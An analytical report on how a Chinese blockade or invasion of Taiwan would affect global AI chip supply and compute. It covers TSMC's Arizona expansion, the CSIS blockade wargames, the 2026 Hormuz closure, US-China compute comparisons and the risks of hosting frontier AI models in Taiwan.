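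Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng Li-chiun, who negotiated the deal for Taiwan, later called that impossible. The agreement was therefore clearer about how much Taiwanese companies would invest than about how much of the industry would move.

TSMC added another $100 billion to its U.S. investment in July, for a total of $265 billion, or more than four times its capital budget for 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the trade deal. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, mostly credited demand from American customers. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he told an analyst that "the schedule will depend on the market situation". If demand for AI chips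 fell, the factories could come later, and the United States would depend on Taiwan for longer.

On 4 December Trump and Wei attended the groundbreaking for a fifth Arizona fab, and Trump announced that TSMC's total investment had reached $365 billion. He had counted the July pledge twice. TSMC said the same day that the figure was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

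### What Arizona makes now

| Arizona plant | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Installing equipment; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm or newer | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation under way by July |
| Fifth fab | 1.4 nm | Construction just begun; no production date |

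TSMC's first Arizona fab already contributes to the company's profits (Monica Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said at the groundbreaking that the site would make more than 100 million chips for Apple this year (Focal News, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure*, 2026). Apple's chips are much smaller than AI chips, so the same wafers would yield far fewer AI processors, which would still need advanced packaging. TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Joseph Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026).

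TSMC is still building more in Taiwan than abroad. As of October, it planned to build 13 new advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six elsewhere, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It was also assessing sites in Texas.

Taiwan's government lets TSMC make chips abroad only with processes at least two generations older than its newest at home, a limit officials call the N-2 rule. TSMC began mass-producing 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before its Arizona site is due to. This gap matters less for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips usually use a process slightly behind the newest. But the best AI chips may well use 2-nanometer processes by the time Arizona's 3-nanometer output is large.

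### Abandonment, targets and closer ties

Remarks by American politicians give some support to the fear that onshoring will make Taiwan easier to abandon. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, suggested that the United States should stop defending Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips. In Taiwan, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of "selling TSMC" to Washington as a "protection fee".

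Lutnick has argued the opposite, asking how he could protect Taiwan if it made 95 percent of the chips. Denny Roy, in Asia Times, thinks this makes no sense because an F-35 takes 18 months to build and a destroyer five years, so a chip shortage would affect the weapons America could build later, not the forces it could send immediately. Roy suspects Lutnick's argument is a sign that Washington may not intervene at all.

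Supporters say onshoring makes Taiwan less of a target. If American AI companies could get enough chips elsewhere, China would gain little by destroying TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Thompson and others who fear a preventive attack see this as the main benefit of onshoring.

Others think that building Taiwanese chip factories in the United States ties the two economies together. Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, a lawyer in Taiwan, writes in Ketagalan Media that factories in Arizona give American workers, investors and politicians a stake in Taiwan's stability. He argues that Taiwan keeps its leverage because the newest processes, the engineers and the research stay on the island. He compares Arizona to a factory for the iPhone 15 while Taiwan makes the iPhone 17 and designs the next one. But he warns that if Washington pushes hard enough to erase that lead, Taiwan will lose its protection.

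These claims depend on how well the chip factories in Arizona could run if Taiwan were lost. If they needed engineers and research from Taiwan, they would tie the American and Taiwanese economies together, but an attack on the island would disrupt them too, so Taiwan would remain a target. If they could run on their own, destroying the factories in Taiwan would achieve less, but Americans would also have less reason to protect those factories. For now, American production of AI chips depends heavily on Taiwan.

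Suppose Arizona eventually could manage alone. Let N be what Beijing would gain by denying Taiwan's chips to American AI companies, and u the amount that those chips add to the chance of American intervention. Moving production abroad removes both. Using the earlier terms, p₀ and p₁ are China's chances of success without and with American intervention, and D is the extra cost of fighting the United States. Onshoring then strengthens deterrence if

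N > u × [(p₀ − p₁)V + D].

If V is 100, D is 20, and p₀ and p₁ are 80 and 40 percent, the term in brackets is 60. With N at 4, the starting value of China's AI motive in the earlier calculation, onshoring strengthens deterrence as long as chips add less than about 7 percentage points (u) to the chance that America would fight. The increase may well be that small in an invasion that ruined the factories, but it would be larger in a blockade that spared them, making onshoring more likely to weaken deterrence.

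### Opinion in Taiwan

ISDP writes that recent polls show Taiwanese people believe in the silicon shield, though it gives no figures. People who believe in it have reason to worry about the factories in Arizona, but they might accept them in exchange for American support. A poll would have to ask about this trade-off directly to show whether they would.

Roy reports that Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party and the opposition Kuomintang both reject moving half of the island's chipmaking to the United States. Kuomintang politicians have gone further, saying that TSMC should suspend its American investments and that it will become "USMC". The parties differ partly because the Kuomintang favors closer ties with China, while the ruling party prefers friendly democracies. Chinese state media also complain that TSMC is becoming American, to encourage Taiwanese people to doubt the United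 States. If the Arizona factories convinced many of them that Washington was preparing to abandon Taiwan, that could weaken their will to resist, whatever Washington intended.

### The years before Arizona is ready

As production moves abroad, the share of AI chips made in Taiwan should fall while the number made there keeps rising. If Arizona makes 5 percent of TSMC's AI chips in 2026 and 30 percent in 2030, and total output doubles every year, Taiwan's share falls from 95 to 70 percent. Its output in 2030, however, is 16 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or almost 12 times its 2026 level. A war in 2030 would therefore take away a smaller share of new AI compute than a war today, but destroy far more production.

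American willingness to defend Taiwan could fall before American dependence on it does. Politicians can announce that the country no longer needs Taiwan as soon as they expect this to become true, and Trump's goal of having half the chip business by the end of his term encourages such early announcements. Replacing Taiwan's factories takes longer. TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that most of the company's spending that year would not add to supply until 2028 or 2029. Beijing could therefore face a United States that is less committed to Taiwan while American AI companies still rely on it, which is the worst combination for deterrence.

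Companies have little reason to reduce their dependence on Taiwan quickly. Thompson thinks it is hard to get them to pay for protection against a war that may never come. He expects them to move orders to Intel or Samsung only when TSMC's shortages cost them enough revenue, which would also make them less dependent on Taiwan.

Thompson's plan was meant for the years in which the United States is still building its own chip supply. He wants China to depend on Taiwan during that time, and calls this the price "that needs to be paid in the meantime". But Chinese leaders can read the plan too, and would have reason to expect Washington to cut them off again once American factories were ready. Selling them chips only until then might restrain Beijing at first, but give it a reason to act as the cutoff approached.

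## What would a blockade or war do to the supply of AI compute?

China could stop the flow of AI chips from Taiwan with a blockade, without attacking any factories. Fabs need constant electricity, and Taiwan makes most of its electricity from fuel that arrives by ship. The power would probably fail before the fabs ran out of gases and chemicals. The factories could survive a blockade, but an invasion could destroy them. The damage to AI would depend mostly on how long chip production stopped and how much compute each country already had.

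### Fuel

Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). In 2025 natural gas produced 48 percent of its electricity and coal 35 percent, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Taiwan's last nuclear reactor closed that May. The gas arrives by tanker as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which must be kept extremely cold and is hard to store. The US Energy Information Administration's *2026 Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026) put the stock at 10 to 11 days of use. Taiwan plans to hold 14 days' worth from 2027. It also has about 40 days of coal and 140 days of crude oil, but oil generates little of its electricity.

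TSMC uses about 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and CSIS expects its share to reach 15 percent around 2030. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) put TSMC's 2024 consumption at 25,000 gigawatt-hours, or 8 percent of Taiwan's total, which implies a total of about 310,000 gigawatt-hours. Taipower projects that chipmaking as a whole will use 52,000 gigawatt-hours in 2026, which would be about a sixth of the 2024 total.

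Running out of gas would therefore not force the fabs to close at once. About half of Taiwan's electricity would remain while the coal lasted, and the government could cut off other users to give the fabs the sixth of normal supply they need. Fox News reported that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks a blockade could halve power generation within weeks and make Taiwan's leaders choose between hospitals and chipmakers. If supply fell to 20 percent of normal, the chip industry would need more than four-fifths of what was left, which is more than any government could give it.

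### Twenty-six wargames

The most detailed public study of a blockade, *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), describes 26 wargames that CSIS ran. In the scenario, set in 2028, China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan and orders ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection, and Taiwan decides to resist.

Each side has four levels of escalation. China can board ships with its coast guard and maritime militia, use submarines and mines, attack ships openly offshore, or fight a wider war that includes strikes on Taiwan and on American forces. On the other side, Taiwan defends only the waters close to its coast at the first level and fights throughout the exclusion zone at the second. The United States joins the fighting inside the zone at the third level and attacks Chinese forces beyond it, including on the mainland, at the fourth. The researchers fixed these levels in 21 of the games and let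 the players choose in the other five.

The games ran in weekly turns for up to 20 weeks. Separate models calculated which merchant ships would be available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity, economy and society.

The researchers first calculated what would happen if nothing got through. Gas ran out in about 10 days, coal in 7 weeks and oil in 20. Electricity fell to 20 percent of normal in week nine, enough only for emergency services, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) pointed out that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level. With bigger fuel stocks and other measures taken in advance, Taiwan still had 80 percent of its electricity in week eight. If it relied more on gas and less on coal and nuclear power, it was already down to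 20 percent by then.

| Chinese action | Response | Result in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding by coast guard and militia | Taiwan alone | Taiwan could defeat the blockade |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan alone, with American munitions | China sank 40 percent of inbound ships |
| Open attacks offshore | American and Taiwanese convoys | Electricity fell to 35 percent, then recovered fully within 20 weeks |
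| Free choice (five games) | Free choice | Two games ended with missiles hitting mainland China, Guam and Japan |

The convoys in the third row succeeded, but the United States and Taiwan lost more than 100 merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. If the fabs shut down during the low point, they would have had to start again with new wafers, each of which takes about three months to process. AI companies would then have missed several months of deliveries, even in the game that ended with the power on.

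These results are better evidence about fuel and shipping than about chips, because the models did not include fabs. The researchers also excluded nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist. The assumption of resistance matters most, because a government that gave in before the coal ran out might keep its fabs running almost without a pause, on Beijing's terms. In an earlier tabletop exercise that FDD (2025) ran with the Taiwan Academy of Banking and Finance, China avoided force and relied on friction to make Taipei comply.

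### Freight and chemicals

In the CSIS games, an airlift could bring in only a small percentage of normal deliveries because fuel is so bulky. Finished chips are compact enough to fly out. If a packaged AI processor and its board weighed 2 kilograms, a million of them would weigh 2,000 tonnes, or about 20 loads for a large cargo plane. A few weeks of flights could therefore carry out the stock that had built up on the island, if Beijing tolerated the flights or American fighters protected them. Ordinary airlines would probably stop flying, just as shipping companies stopped sailing in the games once China began seizing vessels.

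Incoming supplies are a harder problem. Memory chips, photoresist and spare parts are light enough to fly in, but TSMC needs all of them to keep making AI processors, and photoresist spoils, so it can't be stockpiled for long.

Helium looked like the weakest point before 2026. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and find leaks, and it has no substitute at large scale. In 2025, 86 percent of Taiwan's helium imports came from Qatar, according to Simorre's memo for the French institute Ifri, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). But TSMC expanded its recycling after earlier shortages, and recovery rates now reach 80 to 90 percent. Helium that would last a fab one month without recycling would last five months at 80 percent recovery and ten at 90 percent, and electricity would fail long before then.

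### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The closure cut off about a fifth of the world's LNG and a third of its helium. Taiwan was badly exposed because Qatar had supplied 34 percent of its LNG, which generated about 16 percent of its electricity. Iranian strikes also damaged the gas plants at Ras Laffan in Qatar, and Simorre reports that repairs could take three to five years.

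In April Epoch AI predicted that even a long closure was unlikely to interrupt AI chip production, mostly because chipmakers could afford higher prices for energy and helium. TSMC spent roughly $3 billion on electricity in 2024, about 3 percent of its revenue, and its operating margin was above 50 percent. Nvidia, which sells many of the chips, has a gross margin of 70 to 75 percent. TSMC could absorb a doubling of power prices or pass it on to Nvidia. Epoch AI thought power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs, and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent. It also expected chipmakers' high margins to let them outbid other users of helium.

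The prediction has held up so far. CPC, the state company that imports Taiwan's LNG, bought cargoes from the United States, Australia and elsewhere, including some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. CPC expected extra costs of about $6.5 billion by June or July. In August Taipower expected its fuel bill for the year to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The two figures probably overlap, because CPC sells gas to Taipower. But Taiwan had no power shortages in the first months of the war, and supply was still stable in late July, after the fighting had spread to the Red Sea, according to Chuang's *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (2026).

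Helium followed the same pattern, and sales of AI chips kept growing despite the shortage. TSMC told Simorre that it saw no significant impact. By July the United States had become the largest supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China temporarily banned its own helium exports that month. Jingyue Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*, read the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. In October the US government added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). About 30 percent of the world's supply was still cut off in early November (Marketplace 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*).

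Smaller chipmakers had a harder time. A Taiwanese semiconductor expert quoted by Simorre said that many of them cannot recycle helium, and that they faced longer delivery times and shrinking margins. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned in May that the shock could reach American data centers through Southeast Asian countries, which supply goods for them and rely heavily on energy from the Middle East. AI chips are so profitable that they are among the last products to suffer when an input becomes scarce.

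A blockade would take away that advantage. The Hormuz closure made fuel expensive, but TSMC's customers could afford it and tankers could still reach Taiwan. In a blockade, paying more would not bring in fuel if owners refused to risk their tankers. The closure threatened about a sixth of Taiwan's electricity, while a blockade that stopped both gas and coal would threaten more than four-fifths. Japan and South Korea gave up cargoes in 2026 to keep the fabs running, but they could not have delivered them through a Chinese fleet.

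Trade through the Strait of Hormuz was discouragingly slow to recover. The United States and Iran first agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, but on 13 November traffic through the strait was still about 65 percent below its prewar level (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026), and Qatar was loading about half as much LNG as before the war (Bloomberg, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026). Fighting flared up again after April, so the recovery did not take place under a stable peace. Even so, ships might not return to Taiwan for months after Beijing promised to end a blockade.

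China also drew a political lesson. During the crisis it told Taiwanese people that unification would solve their shortages of electricity, gas and oil.

### Destroyed factories and lost engineers

A fab that lost power could restart within months if its staff and machines survived, but a destroyed fab would take years to replace. C.C. Wei's estimate of two to three years to build a new fab assumes that TSMC's engineers are available to equip it. The study that McCallion cites allowed at least three years for replacing all of Taiwan's foundries. People in the chip industry who expect the engineers to be lost as well have guessed that replacement would take a decade.

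The supply of EUV machines would also limit how fast lost fabs could be replaced. ASML sells roughly 50 a year, so replacing 100 would take two years of its output, even if no other customer bought any. Engineers at each new fab would then have to learn to make chips with few defects. TSMC's engineers learn this faster than its rivals' do, partly because its best engineers work close to its factories.

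Existing plants could fill some of the gap sooner. TSMC's first Arizona fab is already running, but its AI chips would still need packaging, which is done mostly in Taiwan. Intel and Samsung also have advanced fabs, but designers would usually need one to three years to adapt their chips to a different process. If a war began in early 2027, there would therefore be very little new supply in the first year, and perhaps a useful amount in the second or third.

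### The cost to the world economy

Estimates of the total economic damage are very large and rough. Erickson (2024) warned that if China annexed Taiwan by coercion, a major disruption of chip supplies could cost the world as much as the Second World War did, or more. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. Its estimate includes lost trade with China and a financial shock as well as the loss of chips. Flournoy's $2 trillion estimate was only for the first year without TSMC.

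Economists have never observed a shock like this, so these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly companies could find substitutes. All of them put the loss at many times TSMC's sales of $122 billion. In a slump on this scale, AI companies would probably cancel some planned data centers even if the chips were available.

### How far the stock would fall behind

With sales doubling every nine months, a year without new supply would leave the stock of AI compute at about 40 percent of its planned level, as calculated earlier. After n years the share is

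2^(−4n/3),

which gives 16 percent after two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a way to check the rate. It estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which would imply 33 percent and 11 percent. If growth had been about to slow to one doubling a year, the figures would be 50 and 25 percent.

Data centers would still receive some chips that had already been sold. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install. The other 4 million equaled a quarter of the running stock. Some uninstalled chips would be stuck with server makers in Taiwan, but most would probably be abroad.

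Arizona, Samsung and Intel would add something too. Let f be the share of planned new production that survives. If the running stock is 1, the pipeline adds 0.26. The planned stock is 2.52 after one year and 6.35 after two, and of that 1.26 and 5.09 would have come from new production. The stock as a share of the plan is then

(1.26 + 1.26f) / 2.52 after one year, and (1.26 + 5.09f) / 6.35 after two.

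| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No chips arrive at all | 40% | 16% |
| Only chips already sold arrive | 50% | 20% |
| The same, and 10% of new production survives | 55% | 28% |
| The same, and 20% of new production survives | 60% | 36% |

Ten percent looks optimistic for the first year, because so much of the packaging is in Taiwan. The calculation also leaves out chips that break down and cannot be replaced. If 5 percent failed each year, the 40 percent in the first row would fall to 38.

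A temporary halt would do much less lasting damage. If a blockade stopped all deliveries for nine months and they then resumed at the rate originally planned for that date, the stock would be at 84 percent of the plan two years after the blockade began, because so much of the planned compute would have come in the second year. This assumes that TSMC keeps building and equipping new fabs during the blockade. If its expansion stopped as well, everything would run nine months late. The planned stock doubles every nine months, so the actual stock would be half the planned level. The result would probably fall between these two cases, and closer to half if the blockade kept ASML's machines and engineers out of Taiwan.

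### Taking compute from other users

Frontier developers could increase their compute for a while even if the world's total stopped growing, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and image and video generators.

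If the five developers had 45 percent of the world's AI compute and took over enough of the rest to reach 90 percent, their compute would double. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, so for a company on that path, the added compute would make up for only half a year of lost growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. If those two alone reached 90 percent, their compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 to 6, which is a little over a year's growth at OpenAI's rate.

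Neither outcome is likely to happen completely. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and earn much of their money from the recommendation systems that run on it. But rivals already rent compute to each other if the price is high enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30 percent by May because of demand alone, and they would rise much further after a cutoff. Governments could also order companies to give some users priority.

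Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's compute over the next few years, so they could divert less from other users in a 2029 war than in a 2027 war.

### Would the United States lose more than China?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued that stopping Taiwan's production would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Rough estimates of each country's stock of AI compute support this claim but cast doubt on a stronger one, that an invasion could give China a decisive lead.

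If the total of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the world would end the year with about 50 million. At Epoch AI's shares of 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, the United States would have 36 million and China 5 million. In one scenario, a war then stops all new supply to the United States, while China can no longer import or smuggle in chips but keeps its own factories.

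China's own output is small. Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia. The world added roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so even if Nvidia had made all of them, Huawei would have made fewer than 1.2 million. In the scenario used here, China makes 1 million in the first year of the war and doubles its output every year.

| Years after the cutoff | United States (millions) | China (millions) | American advantage |
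|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 5 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 6 to 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 8 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 36 | 20 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 36 | 36 | Equal |

The United States would lose more compute than China, both proportionally and in absolute terms. After one year, the United States would have 40 percent of the compute it had planned. China would have 48 percent of what it would have had by growing at the world's rate, or 6 million H100-equivalents instead of 12.6 million. After two years, the United States would have 16 percent and China 25 percent. In absolute terms, the American shortfall in the first year would be about eight times China's.

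But China would need about five years to catch up, and would have less compute than the United States until then. Changing the assumptions moves the date by only one or two years. If Chinese output tripled every year, China would catch up in just under four years. If it grew by half each year, catching up would take almost seven. If China started with 2 million instead of 1 million and doubled output every year, it would take four.

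The assumption that the United States would get no new chips for so long is harder to defend. On these figures, it added about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Arizona, Intel and Samsung could supply a tenth of that, 2.2 million a year, and never expanded, China would catch up after about five and a half years. If their output doubled every year as China's did, China would never catch up, because it would add less each year than the United States. Five years is also enough time to build new fabs, even on the slower estimates that assume TSMC's engineers survive.

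China's output might not double every year either. An embargo after an attack would cut off the foreign spare parts, chemicals and memory chips that its chipmakers still buy, and fighting could damage their factories. But Beijing would have good reason to give its AI industry priority for whatever those factories made, and a wider war could also stop South Korea's memory plants and Samsung's fabs, which are close to the fighting. China would overtake the United States only if a war crippled chipmaking in Taiwan and its neighbors for years but spared China's factories, and if American rebuilding went badly.

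## What would change if frontier models were trained and run in Taiwan?

Estimates of what a war would do to American AI companies assume that their installed chips are far from the fighting, which is true today because almost no frontier work runs in Taiwan. If a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trained and ran its models there, an attack could also destroy chips already in use, cut off customers abroad and perhaps let China obtain a frontier model.

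Researchers have hardly studied this possibility directly. The closest evidence comes from the Gulf, where Iran hit American data centers in March 2026, and from a debate about whether governments would sabotage each other's AI projects. Most conclusions about Taiwan are inferences from these two sources, and those about capture are the least certain.

### Three possible sizes

Data centers of every kind use less than 1 percent of Taiwan's electricity, according to The Reporter's *Taiwan's Data Centers Still Use Less Than 1% of the Island's Electricity* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026) reports that the digital ministry wants to add, within a year, the computing power of more than 10,000 GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI. Even if each GPU were worth five of Nvidia's H100s, that would be only about 0.1 percent of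 the world's AI compute.

A second case is one gigawatt by the early 2030s, which is close to what developers have applied for through 2035. In a third case, one frontier developer puts 40 percent of its compute in Taiwan. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic might each have about 10 percent of the world's AI compute. The table uses the January 2026 average of 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and rough estimates of 50 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 5 million in China at the end of 2026.

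| Case | Power | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Compared with China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn's running and planned centers | 32 MW | 46,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| One gigawatt | 1,000 MW | 1.4 million | 3% | 29% |
| 40% of one developer's compute | 1,400 MW | 2 million | 4% | 40% |

Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a gigawatt in 2031 would power more compute than this, but probably a smaller share of the world's total. Even at the developer's present size, the third case would need more power than all the applications through 2035, and by then it would need several times more. It could happen only if Taiwan's government gave AI much higher priority for electricity than other users.

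### What Iran did to data centers in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS's statement, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), listed structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. AWS keeps its three UAE zones separate so that one can fail without the others, but two were badly impaired. AWS advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to other regions.

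Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages hit banks and payment systems. Repairs took far longer than AWS first expected. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the log of a database company that rents space from AWS, recorded an initial estimate of "at least a day". By April customers in Bahrain could not run or move their databases, and at the end of that month AWS expected recovery to take several more months. In September MongoDB wrote that the problem was continuing. It had told customers with copies in other regions to expect little or no impact, but it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain.

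Iran probably chose the targets on purpose. Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest in RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran wanted to scare off investors, disrupt daily life and perhaps find out whether the sites served American or Israeli forces. They doubt that Iran knew whether they did. American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on its bases, according to Georgia Tech, which cites the legal forum Just Security.

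These were ordinary cloud data centers, but Iran soon threatened an AI site as well. In early April its armed forces released a video of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI complex that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. Iran threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

After the Iranian attacks, the UAE kept building but will now probably spread most of its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, with air defenses and some underground halls (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete by December (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). Soliman (*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, 2026) argues that the strikes failed because the region still has cheap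 energy and long-term state funding, but notes that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war ended.

Taiwan would be harder to defend than the Gulf. By Soliman's figures, Gulf defenses stopped about 95 percent of the roughly 7,400 missiles and drones that Iran launched up to 6 May, but about 400 got through. Very few of those hit AWS, yet they crippled two of its regions for months. China has a much larger arsenal than Iran, is closer to its target and, in a war over the island, would have strong reason to concentrate its fire there. Taiwan is also too small to gain much by spreading sites out, and its data centers lack the Gulf's cheap energy.

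### Losing installed chips and new supply together

If Iran had destroyed every AI chip in the Gulf, TSMC could have made replacements, but a war that destroyed a data center in Taiwan would probably also stop TSMC's factories there.

Suppose the developer in the third case lost its Taiwanese cluster, and with it 40 percent of its compute, while TSMC kept working. If the developer's compute had been growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, it would regain its old size after t years, where

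0.6 × 4^t = 1, so t ≈ 0.37,

or between four and five months. If war stopped deliveries as well, the developer would have 15 percent of its planned compute a year later, compared with 25 percent if it had kept everything outside Taiwan. It could rent more from others, but in a shortage that would be very expensive.

Hosting AI chips in Taiwan adds little to the global damage. A year without new chips would leave the world with about 60 percent less AI compute than planned, and losing the chips hosted in Taiwan would remove only another 3 or 4 percent of the existing stock. The harm from losing them falls mostly on the company that put them there.

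A blockade could stop these services without damaging any buildings, by cutting the electricity supply. A gigawatt cluster running all year would use about 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 3 percent of Taiwan's electricity. If supply fell to a fifth of normal, as CSIS calculates it would if no ships got through, the cluster would need a seventh of what was left. Taiwan's government would be unlikely to use that much power for foreign customers, and it would probably switch the cluster off well before the fabs, which make far more money for Taiwan.

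China could also cut the undersea cables. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) treats such pressure as more likely than an all-out invasion, and discusses cable sabotage alongside quarantine and blockade. If the cables failed, customers abroad would immediately lose access to models run in Taiwan, even if all the chips there still worked. A training run could continue, because it needs little outside communication once the data is on site. A developer with spare chips elsewhere could redirect its customers within minutes, but one that had just lost 40 percent of its compute would have to drop some customers or stop training new models.

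### Capturing chips and model weights

Captured data centers would be easier for China to use than captured fabs. An AI chip needs electricity, cooling and software, and Chinese companies already run large numbers of smuggled Nvidia chips without the maker's help. Troops could also truck the servers to a port and ship them to the mainland.

By the table's figures, capturing the gigawatt cluster intact would increase China's AI compute by more than a quarter. That gain would be significant but small compared with the losses from a war, since the United States added that much compute about every three weeks in 2026. Staff could also wreck the chips before troops arrived, which is much easier than ruining a fab beyond repair.

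Model weights could be worth more than the chips, because a copy would give Chinese developers a frontier model without the cost of training it. No company has had to protect its weights after an invasion, so any estimate of how well one could is inferred from how the technology works.

Encryption scrambles the weights in storage. If the company keeps the keys abroad, troops who capture switched-off servers can't read the weights. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a running server is more exposed. Some newer AI chips decrypt data only inside the processor. That makes theft harder, but a laboratory that has the hardware and can spend months on it may still extract the weights. Encryption also doesn't stop China from using the chips for its own models.

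Remote shutdown could erase the keys and perhaps lock the chips, but China could cut the cables before the command arrived, as it could with ASML's switch. The company could instead use keys that expire unless it renews them from abroad every few hours. If China cut the cables, the keys would expire and the weights would stay locked. But an accidental cable failure would also shut the cluster down, so the company would have to choose between reliable service and protection against theft.

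Off-site copies protect the developer from losing its model, as MongoDB's customers found with their databases, but they do not make the copy in Taiwan any harder to steal. They are quick to make. If the weights take up one terabyte, a 10-gigabit connection can send them abroad in about 13 minutes, and a 100-megabit satellite link can do it in about 22 hours. The saved state of an unfinished training run takes up several times more space, but a company that sent a copy abroad every day would lose at most a day's work.

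China might not need to invade to get the model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states could already access their secrets. If they are right, capturing the servers would give China little beyond the chips. Hosting the models in Taiwan could still make peacetime theft easier, because more people with physical access to the servers would be within reach of Chinese recruiters.

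### Would an American company's presence protect Taiwan?

Engineers at a data center would not make an American promise to defend Taiwan believable the way troops in Western Europe did for American promises there during the Cold War. There would be few engineers, they could fly home, and their employer could move its work abroad before they left.

The Gulf shows how quickly companies can move software out of a war zone. Within two days of the first strikes, AWS was advising customers to consider leaving, and Amazon later said that a large number were running their applications from other parts of the world. A company with shareholders and a frontier model to protect would probably move its software out of Taiwan early, perhaps as soon as China announced a large exercise, but the chips would stay behind. If the move became public, both the Taiwanese public and Beijing could take it as a sign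 that Americans expected to lose the island.

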